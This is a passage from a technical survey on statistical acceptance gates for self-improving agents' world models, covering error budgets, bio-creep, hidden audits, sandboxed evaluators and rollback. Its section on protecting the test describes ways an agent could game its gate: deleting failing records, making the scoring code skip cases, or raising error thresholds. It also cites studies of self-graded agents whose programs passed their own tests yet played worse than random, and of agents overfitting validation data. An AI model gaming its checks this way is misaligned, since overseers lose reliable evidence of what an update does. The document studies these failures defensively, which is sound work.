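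$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)}\times\frac{1}{K^{p+1}\binom{t-1}{p}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the total risk for the whole run. With $\alpha=0.05$, four candidates per round, round 10 and two earlier promotions, the calculation goes like this:

- The two promotions could have happened in any 2 of the 9 earlier rounds, which gives 36 possibilities.
- Each could have gone to any of four candidates, so there are 36 × 16 = 576 possible histories.
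- Each history leads to four new candidates, so there are 2,304 comparisons to cover.
- The first fraction in the formula is 0.05 / (110 × 12), or about 0.000038, and these comparisons share it.
- Each comparison gets about $1.6\times10^{-8}$.

REUSE allots only part of this budget to the sign test and the rest to a lower limit on the agent's total improvement. Our candidate, with 30 wins and 12 losses, has a p-value of 0.004, so it fails by a wide margin. If the sign test gets half the budget, the candidate would have to win at least 39 of the 42 disagreements. In the first round, with only one candidate to test, the sign test's budget would have been 0.006, and 30 wins would have been enough.

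The price in data is lower than these tiny numbers suggest. The smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about

$$\Delta_{\min}=\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of test cases and $d$ is the share on which the models disagree. Detecting our candidate's 1.8-point gain in round 10 would take about 4,800 cases instead of 1,000. In round 200, with eight candidates per round and three earlier promotions, the budget is over a billion times smaller, but the logarithm only about doubles the number of cases.

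With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every promotion in the run is a real improvement. This holds if the test cases are drawn independently from the conditions that matter for the agent, and if the promotion decisions are the only information revealed about those cases.

### What the budget bought in practice

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a loop in which a language model improves a program that classifies forest cover. The language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. They ran each method 30 times and measured the true gains on 50,000 further cases. This table compares four of the eight methods:

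| Acceptance rule | Gain in points, 2,000 test cases | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Gain in points, 10,000 test cases | False promotions in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the candidates, if above the incumbent | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 71 |
| Separate 5 per cent test for each candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| Bonferroni | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

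REUSE made no false promotions and still gained as much as the rule that made 75. Those 75, about a fifth of the rule's promotions, did little harm, and the gains from the rule's good promotions more than offset them.

It is less clear why REUSE did so much better than Bonferroni with 2,000 cases, a gap that mostly disappeared with 10,000. If half its budget goes to the sign test, REUSE's threshold is 25 times as generous as Bonferroni's in the first round but stricter from the seventh round on, even if it has promoted nothing. The formula can therefore explain the gap only if early promotions mattered a lot. The experiment is also too small to check the 5 per cent guarantee. Even if 9 per cent of runs contained a false promotion, 30 runs without one would happen about 6 per cent of the time.

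### Fresh evidence for each candidate

An agent that keeps acting can collect new observations after it has fixed a candidate. These can't have influenced the candidate, so the agent no longer has to count histories. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) builds on this by adapting Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after formally proving that the change is useful. The statistical version replaces the proof with a test on fresh evidence.

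Each confirmation attempt $k$ gets its own error level $\alpha_k$, for example

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},\qquad \sum_{k\ge1}\alpha_k=\delta.$$

The chance that attempt $k$ ends in a false promotion is at most $\alpha_k$, so the chance of even one false promotion in a run of any length is at most $\delta$. Failed attempts count toward $k$, and restarting the agent must not reset it. With $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha_{10}$ is 0.00045. Our 30-to-12 candidate would pass on any of the first three attempts but fail on any later one.

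Wu and colleagues tested the method on a small numerical problem where they knew the true value of every setting. The agent adjusts how finely a program divides the area under a curve to estimate it, and its score is the percentage of 36 curves whose area the program estimates to within a tolerance. Each policy ran 2,000 times with 40 proposals per run. "Quick screen" means accepting any proposal that looks better on eight test pairs.

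| Tolerance | Policy | Runs with a false promotion | Final score | Test pairs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Quick screen only | 76.5% | 75.82 | 320 |
| 0.001 | 5 per cent test for each candidate | 0% | 77.68 | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.66 | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0% | 47.22 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Quick screen only | 0% | 60.96 | 320 |
| 0.0001 | 5 per cent test for each candidate | 0% | 60.96 | 859 |
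| 0.0001 | Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 60.96 | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0% | 33.33 | 0 |

A proper test clearly helped at the looser tolerance, but it gained less than two points and used eight to nine times as much evidence. On this problem, the budget for the whole run required more evidence than the ordinary 5 per cent test and did not improve the results.

In a second set of simulations, with many useless proposals, the budget did reduce errors. Between 3.4 and 4.0 per cent of runs had a false promotion with separate 5 per cent tests, compared with about 0.2 per cent with the budget. But nearly all the false promotions it prevented were of candidates that made no difference, and it also blocked useful ones. When the largest available gain was small, the agent accepted an average of 0.32 real improvements per run with the budget and 1.30 without it. By the tenth attempt,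 the chance of confirming such a gain was 5 per cent with the budget, compared with 29 per cent under the ordinary test. No test with the budget's error level at that point and the same limit of 512 observations could have exceeded 15 per cent.

A gate of this kind can eventually stop accepting updates. Wu and colleagues prove that if the error levels add up to a finite total and the strength of evidence from each attempt is bounded, the agent will accept only a finite number of updates, even if it runs forever. To keep improving, it needs to gather more evidence per attempt over time.

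They also ran the method on a real image classifier. On 25,000 fresh draws from a fixed pool of images, the first candidate was right where the incumbent was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the gate accepted it. The second candidate had looked 0.4 points better in development, but it was right where the incumbent was wrong 401 times and the reverse happened 405 times, so the gate kept the incumbent.

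### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong

The sign test requires the agent to fix the number of cases in advance. If the agent recalculated the p-value after every case and stopped the first time it fell below 0.05, it would accept far more than 5 per cent of useless candidates. An anytime-valid test allows the agent to check the result after every case and stop at any point.

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, uses a test that works like a betting game. The agent starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fraction $\lambda$ of it on the candidate at each disagreement:

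$$E\leftarrow\begin{cases}E\,(1+\lambda)&\text{if the candidate is right},\\ E\,(1-\lambda)&\text{if the incumbent is right}.\end{cases}$$

The gate accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 20. If the candidate is no better, the game is at best fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. With $\lambda=0.5$, eight wins in a row are enough, because $1.5^8\approx 25.6$. Our candidate's 30 wins and 12 losses give a wealth of $1.5^{30}\times0.5^{12}\approx 47$, so it passes.

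The size of the bet determines which gains the test can detect. With $\lambda=0.5$, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63 per cent of the disagreements, so a candidate that wins 60 per cent will usually fail however many cases there are. With $\lambda=0.2$, the break-even point is 55 per cent, but the wealth takes at least 17 disagreements to reach 20, even if the candidate wins them all.

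ZayxShawn tried PACE on small language models that rewrite their own instructions for solving school mathematics problems, testing each change on the same 40 problems. In one setting, the models' answers varied between runs and no large improvement was available. Accepting every change that raised the score let through 13 to 21 changes per run, and a separate check found 72 to 100 per cent of them useless or harmful. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. In another setting, the initial instructions contained one deliberately harmful line. PACE removed it every time and accepted no other changes.

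An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of cases did as well as PACE in that second setting, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring significant evidence at all. Early stopping mainly reduced the amount of testing, with PACE using about 18 per cent fewer test problems than the rule that accepted every apparent gain.

The guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so an agent that tests 100 useless candidates should still expect up to five false promotions. The guarantee also assumes that each candidate is independent of the test problems, which is no longer true once the agent has used earlier results on the same 40 problems to write the next candidate. In the forest-cover experiment, for example, the rule of separate 5 per cent tests, which Sun and colleagues designed as a fixed-size version of PACE, made four false promotions in 30 runs with the smaller test set.

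### Slow decline through tolerated losses

Repeated non-inferiority tests create a different problem, because small losses can accumulate. Suppose the margin is 2 points and the agent compares each candidate with its current model. If ten successive updates each lower true performance by 1.5 points, all ten can pass, and the agent ends up 15 points worse even though every test result was correct.

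Drug regulators call this bio-creep. Each drug in a series can be acceptably close to the one before it, while the latest is much worse than the first. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the problem in medical software that updates itself. An acceptable update must be non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one, a condition similar to Lonkar's. This doesn't prevent bio-creep, because a non-inferior version can still be slightly worse. With each update, a test for a disease could get slightly better at detecting the sick and slightly worse at clearing the healthy.

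In their simulations, bio-creep happened regularly under simple policies that tested each update at a fixed error level. Policies that controlled the number or proportion of bad approvals over the whole run greatly reduced it and still approved most of the beneficial updates.

Comparing protected abilities with a fixed reference model limits the total loss. However many updates the agent accepts, none can be more than 2 points worse than the reference, apart from testing errors. But a fixed reference doesn't protect anything the agent has learned since. If the incumbent is 10 points better than the reference at predicting levers, an update could lose all 10 and still pass. The agent should therefore move the reference forward from time to time, although losses can then add up again.

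Lonkar handles this with a bridge test. The new reference must itself be non-inferior to the old one, on fresh data, within a margin $\rho_k$. After several such moves, the loss compared with the original reference is at most

$$\epsilon+\sum_k\rho_k.$$

If updates can lose up to 2 points in total and each of three bridges can lose up to 1 point, the agent can lose at most 5 points. This sum is valid only if the measure and the test conditions stay the same throughout. If the world changes between two bridges, the losses are measured under different conditions and can't be meaningfully added.

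### Repair needs the failures that certification must hide

MEMENTO 3, OPINE-World and PatchWorld all repair a program using the cases it got wrong, but REUSE gives the agent only the accept-or-reject decision. A counterexample shows the agent which observation its next program must reproduce, so that observation can no longer provide independent evidence about the program.

The usual answer is to keep two sets of cases, as suggested earlier for PatchWorld. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop that shows a language model its failures on one set of questions and accepts a repair only if accuracy doesn't fall on a second, hidden set. In one run, accuracy rose by 18 points on the first set and 4 on the second. Across five ways of splitting the questions, the final gain on the second set was 5 to 10 points for four splits and 1 point for the other. Nakajima traces the weak result to the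 gate's threshold of zero, which let through changes within the noise. Even with hidden cases, the gate still needs a proper test of whether a change exceeds the noise.

A hidden test set also loses statistical power once developers learn whether their model passed, as *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) notes. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) built a system to monitor this problem, described in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*. Developers may study every error on an open set, while the system keeps a second set hidden. When a model's scores on the two sets diverge, the system signals that the open set needs replacing. It requests a new hidden set when it can no longer guarantee that the current one represents the real conditions.

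Replacing the hidden set every time takes many new cases. By Hubis and colleagues' formulas, measuring one model's error rate to within 3 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence takes about 2,050 cases, and doing this for ten successive models with fresh cases each time takes about 33,300.

An agent that is still acting can get by with fewer new cases by using each observation twice. New episodes go into the hidden set first. Once the gate has used them to decide on a candidate, the agent moves them to the open set, where it can study the failures and repair the next candidate. The agent then needs only as many new cases per decision as the test requires. This works badly for rare events. If an agent has seen five balloons burst, it can't wait for five more before each update, so it has to reuse those cases and accept weaker evidence about such events.

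Hiding cases also makes failures harder to explain. Somebody has to look at a failed case to tell whether the candidate is wrong, the world has changed, the observation is noisy, or the two models use different terms. The agent should diagnose failures on the open set and decide which observations are out of date before it scores the candidate on the hidden set. If it drops tests after seeing which ones the candidate fails, the p-value is no longer valid.

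### When the guarantees weaken

All these tests count each case as separate evidence, but an agent's observations come in episodes. Suppose the 30 wins in our example came from three episodes with the same sticky door, and the 12 losses came from two others. Counted by episode, the candidate has three wins and two losses, and a candidate that was no better would do at least that well half the time. Lonkar recommends sampling whole users, sessions or environments when the cases within them are related. As with the adaptive window, using one result per episode is safer but requires many more episodes.

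Drawing cases at random from the same record doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues show that fresh random draws from a fixed pool give a valid test even if earlier candidates had access to the pool, but the test measures accuracy on the pool itself, so a program that has memorised the record would pass.

Distribution shift also undermines the guarantees, because "better" means better under the conditions that produced the test cases, and a budget for the whole run assumes that those conditions don't change during the run. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, points out that the usual methods for controlling errors over many updates require independent data from one unchanging distribution.

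Feng's alternative controls the average loss instead of the number of false promotions. It runs a range of approval policies, from cautious to optimistic, and shifts weight towards those that would have done well so far. It can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If conditions change by only a limited amount per period, the average loss stays below that penalty plus a small margin, even if every proposed update is bad. This guarantee could help an agent mainly where it has a safe alternative to trusting its world model, such as asking a person or taking a cautious step and observing the result.

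### Reuse often does less harm than the theory allows

The lever example shows what an agent could do to a test set if it tried. To see what agents do in practice, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets for up to several hundred iterations, receiving a score on the same validation data after each one. On all eight datasets, scores on data the agents never used kept pace with the validation scores.

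They suggest that the agents' strategies were too simple to contain much information about the validation data. To check this, they had a language model compress each strategy into 32 tokens and gave the compressed version to a new agent that had only the training data. The new agent came within 5 per cent of the original validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Agents that learned only whether each attempt had beaten their previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores, so restricting feedback, as gates like REUSE do, seems to do little harm to the search.

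Their theoretical limits were much wider than the errors they observed. With 5,000 validation cases, 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sets of answers, and the basic bound allows an error of 4.7 points. The observed errors on five classification datasets were between 0 and 1.9 points.

The results were less reassuring when the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on unseen data. An agent that repairs its world model from failed cases also sees individual examples and can add exceptions for them, even if it isn't trying to cheat. The more reassuring results therefore apply best to a hidden test set that returns only scores or decisions.

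The overall error can also be small even when many individual decisions are bad. In the forest-cover experiment, the rule that promoted the best-looking candidate overstated its final gain by only 0.43 points, although about a fifth of its promotions were worthless. If the agent can easily return to an earlier model, accepting a few worthless updates may do less harm than rejecting useful ones under a strict budget. In that case, a separate test for each candidate on a few thousand hidden cases is a sensible choice. A budget for the whole run is worth the useful updates it rejects when one bad model could lead the agent to do something it can't undo.

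## Protecting the test, trial use and undoing a bad update

An acceptance gate gives no protection if the component that proposes candidates can also change the gate. Suppose a candidate fails on one recorded lever pull. The language model that wrote the candidate could repair its rule for levers. It could also make the candidate pass without improving its predictions, by deleting the pull from the record, making the scoring code skip levers, or raising the number of errors the gate allows.

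### Keeping the proposer away from the test

An agent repairing its model has to read part of the record, but it doesn't need permission to change any of it. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping test suites, scoring scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, the restricted environment in which it runs. This is safer than telling the agent not to touch the files, because the operating system enforces the restriction. The survey also recommends that no update give the agent wider access to files or networks than the previous version had. Otherwise one update could give the agent access to the tests, and the next could use that access.

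*Infinity Machine* (2026) applies these ideas to a research agent that edits its own supporting software. The agent's sandbox does not contain the hidden data or the scoring code. A separate program scores each solution without using the agent's own report of what it ran. If a self-modification produces an unusually large gain, the system holds it for review, which makes sense because an exploit can look like a breakthrough. The developers saw no attempt to read the hidden data, but they did not search the logs systematically, so this is weak evidence that such attempts are rare.

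The separation also has a theoretical justification. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no computable gate can always be right if candidates can depend on its decision. For example, a candidate could run a copy of the gate on itself, then predict badly if the gate would accept it and well if the gate would reject it, making either decision wrong. This is a worst case, and there is no reason for an ordinary world model to contain a copy of the gate. Such a candidate is also much harder to build when the decision depends on observations that the proposer has never seen.

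### The protected verification layer

In the Statistical Gödel Machine, Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data, the statistical test and the record of the error budget in a protected verification layer, which no candidate can rewrite or bypass. An update goes through five steps:

1. The agent proposes changes and may screen them on development data.
2. It selects one candidate. The system freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule, the sampling rule and the statistical test.
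3. The system numbers the attempt and reserves its share of the error budget before revealing any results.
4. It collects the evidence and applies the test. It installs the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough and the model about to be installed is the one it tested.
5. It logs the result and the budget spent, even if the attempt failed or was interrupted.

The order of these steps matters because, if the system deducted only completed tests from the budget, an agent could abandon a test that was going badly and start again without using any of its budget.

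For the check in step 4, the system can compare hashes, which are short fingerprints that change when a file changes. *Paired Exact-Reset Evaluation of a Prediction-Derived Medium-to-Full World-Model Cascade* (2026) describes this kind of sealing in world-model research. The experimenters fixed the hashes, thresholds, main comparison and random seed before seeing any outcomes. They used the previous round's audit data only for development because they had already examined it.

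A change to the evaluator needs its own justification. Suppose the agent finds that the scoring code misreads half-open doors and proposes a correction. The correction may be right, but a candidate's high score under the new code isn't evidence of that. Someone other than the agent should check the new code on cases with known answers, then use it to rescore the incumbent. Changing the evaluator doesn't restore any of the error budget that earlier tests used.

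The gate also needs testing. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a trial in which the gate compared two groups with no change between them. A test that treated every conversational turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98 per cent of the random splits, because a few heavy users could shift a whole rate. The developers switched to a test that groups turns by user. Another useful check is to plant a known fault in a copy of the incumbent and see whether the gate catches it.

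### When agents grade themselves

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured what happens without this separation in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. Seven language models each wrote programs to play five Atari games, along with tests for those programs, and revised both for ten rounds. The researchers then ran the programs in a hidden evaluation under altered conditions, such as controls that sometimes repeat the last action. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, but 15 played worse than random in the hidden evaluation. These programs choose actions instead of predicting observations, but an agent that wrote tests for its own world model would have the same conflict of interest.

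Some agents never found a good way to play, and others found one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, the score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the program kept passing nearly all of its own tests.

Guo and colleagues' remedy, SEAL, plays hidden audit games with both versions. If $b$ is the incumbent's average score and $c$ the candidate's, it accepts the candidate when

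$$c\ge b-\max(\delta_{\min},\,\rho\,|b|),$$

where $\delta_{\min}$ and $\rho$ set the tolerated loss. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the candidate. After a rejection, SEAL keeps both the old program and the old tests. With $\rho=0.1$ and a small $\delta_{\min}$, a candidate scoring 18 could replace an incumbent scoring 20, so a series of small losses could still add up.

They then compared three arrangements on Breakout, giving each the same number of proposals. The results are averages over four language models:

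| Gate | Final score | Loss from best score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| The agent's own tests | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| SEAL | 15.4 | 0.4 |

Most of the gain came from a gate that could keep the old version, even one that used tests written by the agent. SEAL's further 1.5 points are weak evidence that the hidden audit helps, since this was a pilot and SEAL did slightly worse with one of the four models. A larger comparison favours SEAL more clearly, although it did not control for the number of proposals. SEAL scored higher than the agent's own tests with all five models for which both gates finished, for example 30.0 against 13.4 with Gemini 3 Flash.

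Telling the agent its audit scores did not improve its final scores, which were lower than under SEAL for five of six models and the same for the sixth. With three runs per model, some of these differences are probably noise, but there was no sign that hiding the audit scores made the agents perform worse.

Guo and colleagues also show why more careful self-grading may not be enough. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a gate rejects a harmless candidate and $\beta$ the chance that it accepts a harmful one. If the gate uses only evidence the agent can see,

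$$\alpha+\beta\ge 1-\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-).$$

$P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of that evidence for harmless and harmful candidates. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. When it is 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 0.9, whatever rule the gate uses. An outside audit helps only if it separates harmless from harmful candidates better.

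The audit can also be wrong. In one longer run, SEAL accepted a program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the hidden evaluation score from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL rejected all 19 later candidates, so the agent kept the worse of the two accepted programs.

### Counting losses as well as gains

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, propose a way to keep account of a world model's progress over many updates. They reward the agent for each fall in the model's average loss $\mathcal E$ on a fixed, hidden audit, and charge it for each rise:

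$$r_t=\mathcal E(\theta_{t-1})-\mathcal E(\theta_t),\qquad \sum_{t=1}^T r_t=\mathcal E(\theta_0)-\mathcal E(\theta_T).$$

If the reward for each update is the amount by which it reduces the loss, the intermediate losses cancel when the rewards are added up. Suppose the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.5, up to 1.9 and back to 1.5. The rewards are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.4, which add up to the true improvement of 0.5. If increases in the loss weren't penalized, the total would be 0.9, and the agent could keep earning rewards indefinitely by forgetting and relearning the same thing.

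The cancellation requires a fixed audit. When Mittal and Gupta scored progress on data the agent had selected, the total was about 40 times the progress on the hidden audit.

A finite audit adds an error of up to $2\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest gap between measured and true loss for any model the agent might produce. In a simulation to test whether an agent could exploit this error, an attacker submitted 8,000 queries to an audit of 200 cases and received exact scores. Its apparent progress exceeded its true progress by 3.24 in natural-log units, while the allowance for 8,000 models fixed in advance was 1.64. Scoring each query on a fresh subsample reduced the excess to 1.37, which is within the allowance but still large. Rounding the scores, releasing them only when a model clearly beat the previous best, or releasing a single score at the end removed the excess. With 3,200 or more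 cases, the attacker stayed within the allowance even when it received exact scores.

### Why agents should still write some tests

A fixed set of tests covers only the failures its designers thought of. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied people who audit generative AI with the help of agents. Finding a new failure took a lot of exploration, but once auditors found one, they wanted to save it and test later versions for it. The study recommends recording which parts of a test an agent wrote, what the auditor changed, and which versions of the agent and the audited system produced the result.

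An agent can explore its world model in the same way. When it notices a gap in its evidence, as in the piston game described earlier, it can try the missing action and store what happens as a new test. The expected answer comes from the environment, so the agent's mistaken beliefs can't affect it.

An agent that writes its own tests may choose easy questions. Failing these tests should therefore be able to count against a candidate, but passing them should not replace the hidden audit. Faulty tests could also block good candidates. *Infinity Machine* accepts an agent-written verifier automatically only after trying it on known cases, searching it for exploits, and having the final result independently rechecked.

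### Checking against the live environment

A program can pass tests on recorded data and still fail in use. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes an agent that operates phone, desktop and web software. When the agent completes a task such as adding a contact, it turns the successful run into a small program. Each state specifies what the screen should show and each transition specifies an action, so the program is a world model of that one task.

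Before storing a program, PreAct resets the environment, runs the program from the beginning, and has an independent evaluator confirm that it completed the task. This catches a program that presses "Save" without entering the name. When the agent later reuses a stored program, it checks the screen before each action and hands control back to the full agent if something doesn't match.

Results improved over repeated runs with the check before storage, but got worse without it as faulty programs accumulated. Li reports a difference of 1.75 to 2.6 tasks on each of three benchmarks. The check needs a clean reset and a trustworthy evaluator, which benchmarks provide but real settings often lack. Without a reset, for example, an agent that tested a payment program by running it again would make the payment twice.

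### Past seasons and parallel running

Weather forecasters combine tests on past data with a trial alongside the current model. Before the United States replaced an old hurricane model in 2017, the new model's developers tested it on the 2014 to 2016 seasons. According to the National Weather Service (2017), the new model was consistently better at predicting storms' paths and strength in the North Atlantic and Northeast Pacific. A briefing by its parent agency, NOAA (2017), shows that the National Hurricane Center, which had not built the model, evaluated these results before the developers sought final approval.

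The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) took a similar approach to a recent upgrade. In *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling (2025) compared the new version with the current one on over 420 forecasts starting between May 2024 and July 2025. Forecasts of some tropical winds and temperatures improved by up to 7 per cent, but forecasts of temperatures near the ground in the tropics got 1 to 2 per cent worse. The report lists such losses beside the gains and gives likely causes.

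ECMWF's *IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase* (2026) announced that the new version was running in parallel with the old one and that users could test its forecasts. The parallel run began in February 2026, and ECMWF scheduled the switch for 12 May. Developers also had to check systems that depended on the model. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* explains that the upgrade harmed its AI forecasting system, so developers adapted that system using five months of data from early versions of the upgrade. An agent's planner may also need to be checked and adapted when its world model changes.

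An agent's record is a weaker test of its predictive model than past seasons are of a weather model. Forecasts don't change the weather, but an agent's record shows only the results of actions that earlier models led it to take.

### From shadow running to limited use

An agent can also run a candidate model in shadow mode, where the incumbent guides the agent's actions and the candidate only predicts their results. This provides fresh test data at little risk, but it doesn't show what would happen if the agent followed the candidate's plans. The agent should record where the two models would lead it to act differently, since switching will matter in those cases.

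Limited use tests the candidate's own plans. Lonkar suggests restricting the number of tasks, the available tools, the running time or the budget, and setting the stopping conditions in advance. The candidate must not change during the trial, because the audit covered only the frozen version. For a system that can alter records or trigger outside processes, Lonkar suggests shadow mode or human approval instead of live use.

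A short trial, like a small test set, can easily miss a rare failure. Monitoring should therefore continue after the trial, using a statistical test that stays valid when results are checked repeatedly.

An agent should avoid switching models halfway through a task that it can't restart. The National Weather Service's *Upgrade to Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System (HAFS) to version 2.1* (2025) similarly provided for postponing the upgrade if significant weather was expected.

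### Going back to an earlier version

When an update turns out badly, the agent can return to an earlier model if it has kept one. A rulebook and program like MEMENTO 3's are text, so Git, which stores the history of files, can keep every accepted version with the reason for each change. For a neural network, the agent must save the weights. It should also save whatever else the model needs to work, such as its readout and the format of its memory.

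Undoing a bad update requires rebuilding the agent's current internal state as well as restoring the files, because that state came from the bad model. Zhao and colleagues rebuild it after every revision by replaying the record through the new program, and the same procedure works for a restored one. But the old model probably still has the fault that prompted the update, so it would fail MEMENTO 3's exact replay test and the agent could not plan with it. A sensible fallback is to allow the old model temporarily, avoid plans that depend on the known fault, and start a new repair.

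A bad update is also harder to undo when later updates have followed it. Git can remove the bad change and keep the later ones, but the gate tested them together, so what remains is a new candidate that needs its own test. With a neural network, the agent usually has to restore the old weights and repeat the later training.

Changes to an agent's surrounding software can be even harder to undo. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such changes for 600 tasks, along with instructions for reversing them. Of the 478 changes that achieved their purpose, 197 (41 per cent) had instructions that failed to restore the original state when tested under varied conditions. Suppose an update raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The new settings contain only the new limit, so the agent can't restore the old one unless it saved it beforehand. Many failures involved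 more complicated changes, and a richer set of undo operations made 191 of the 197 recoverable in principle. It makes sense to test the undo instructions before installing an update.

Restoring an earlier version of the model cannot undo actions such as sending an email or bursting a balloon. Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before a trial and preparing compensating ones, such as sending a correction, which reduce the damage but do not fully reverse it.

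### Marking what the bad model left behind

The agent also keeps the data it collected while the bad model was in charge. Deleting all of it would be a mistake, because the environment's responses were real and may include the best evidence of what went wrong. But the bad model influenced which actions the agent took, and may have produced some of the stored labels. Different kinds of data therefore need different treatment:

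| Data from the period | What to do after rollback |
|---|---|
| Original observations and actions | Keep, marked with the model that guided them |
| Objects or labels extracted by the bad model | Recompute from the original observations |
| Rules and notes the agent wrote | Check again before use |
| Transitions simulated by the bad model | Remove, and retrain any model that learned from them |
| Observations after a lasting change to the environment | Keep, marked as belonging to a new period |

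This is possible only if the agent labels the data when it records them. The agent should store each transition with the time, the hash of the model that guided the action, and whether that model was in trial or full use. If the agent chose at random among several actions, it should also store the probability of the one it took, so that later tests can use it to weight the data. The update log should also record the reason for the rollback and any compensating actions.

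Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a door is locked, so the agent takes the stairs 500 times. Those trips are good evidence about the stairs but not about the door. If the agent records the door as "locked" each time without trying the handle, the 500 labels are only copies of one mistaken prediction.
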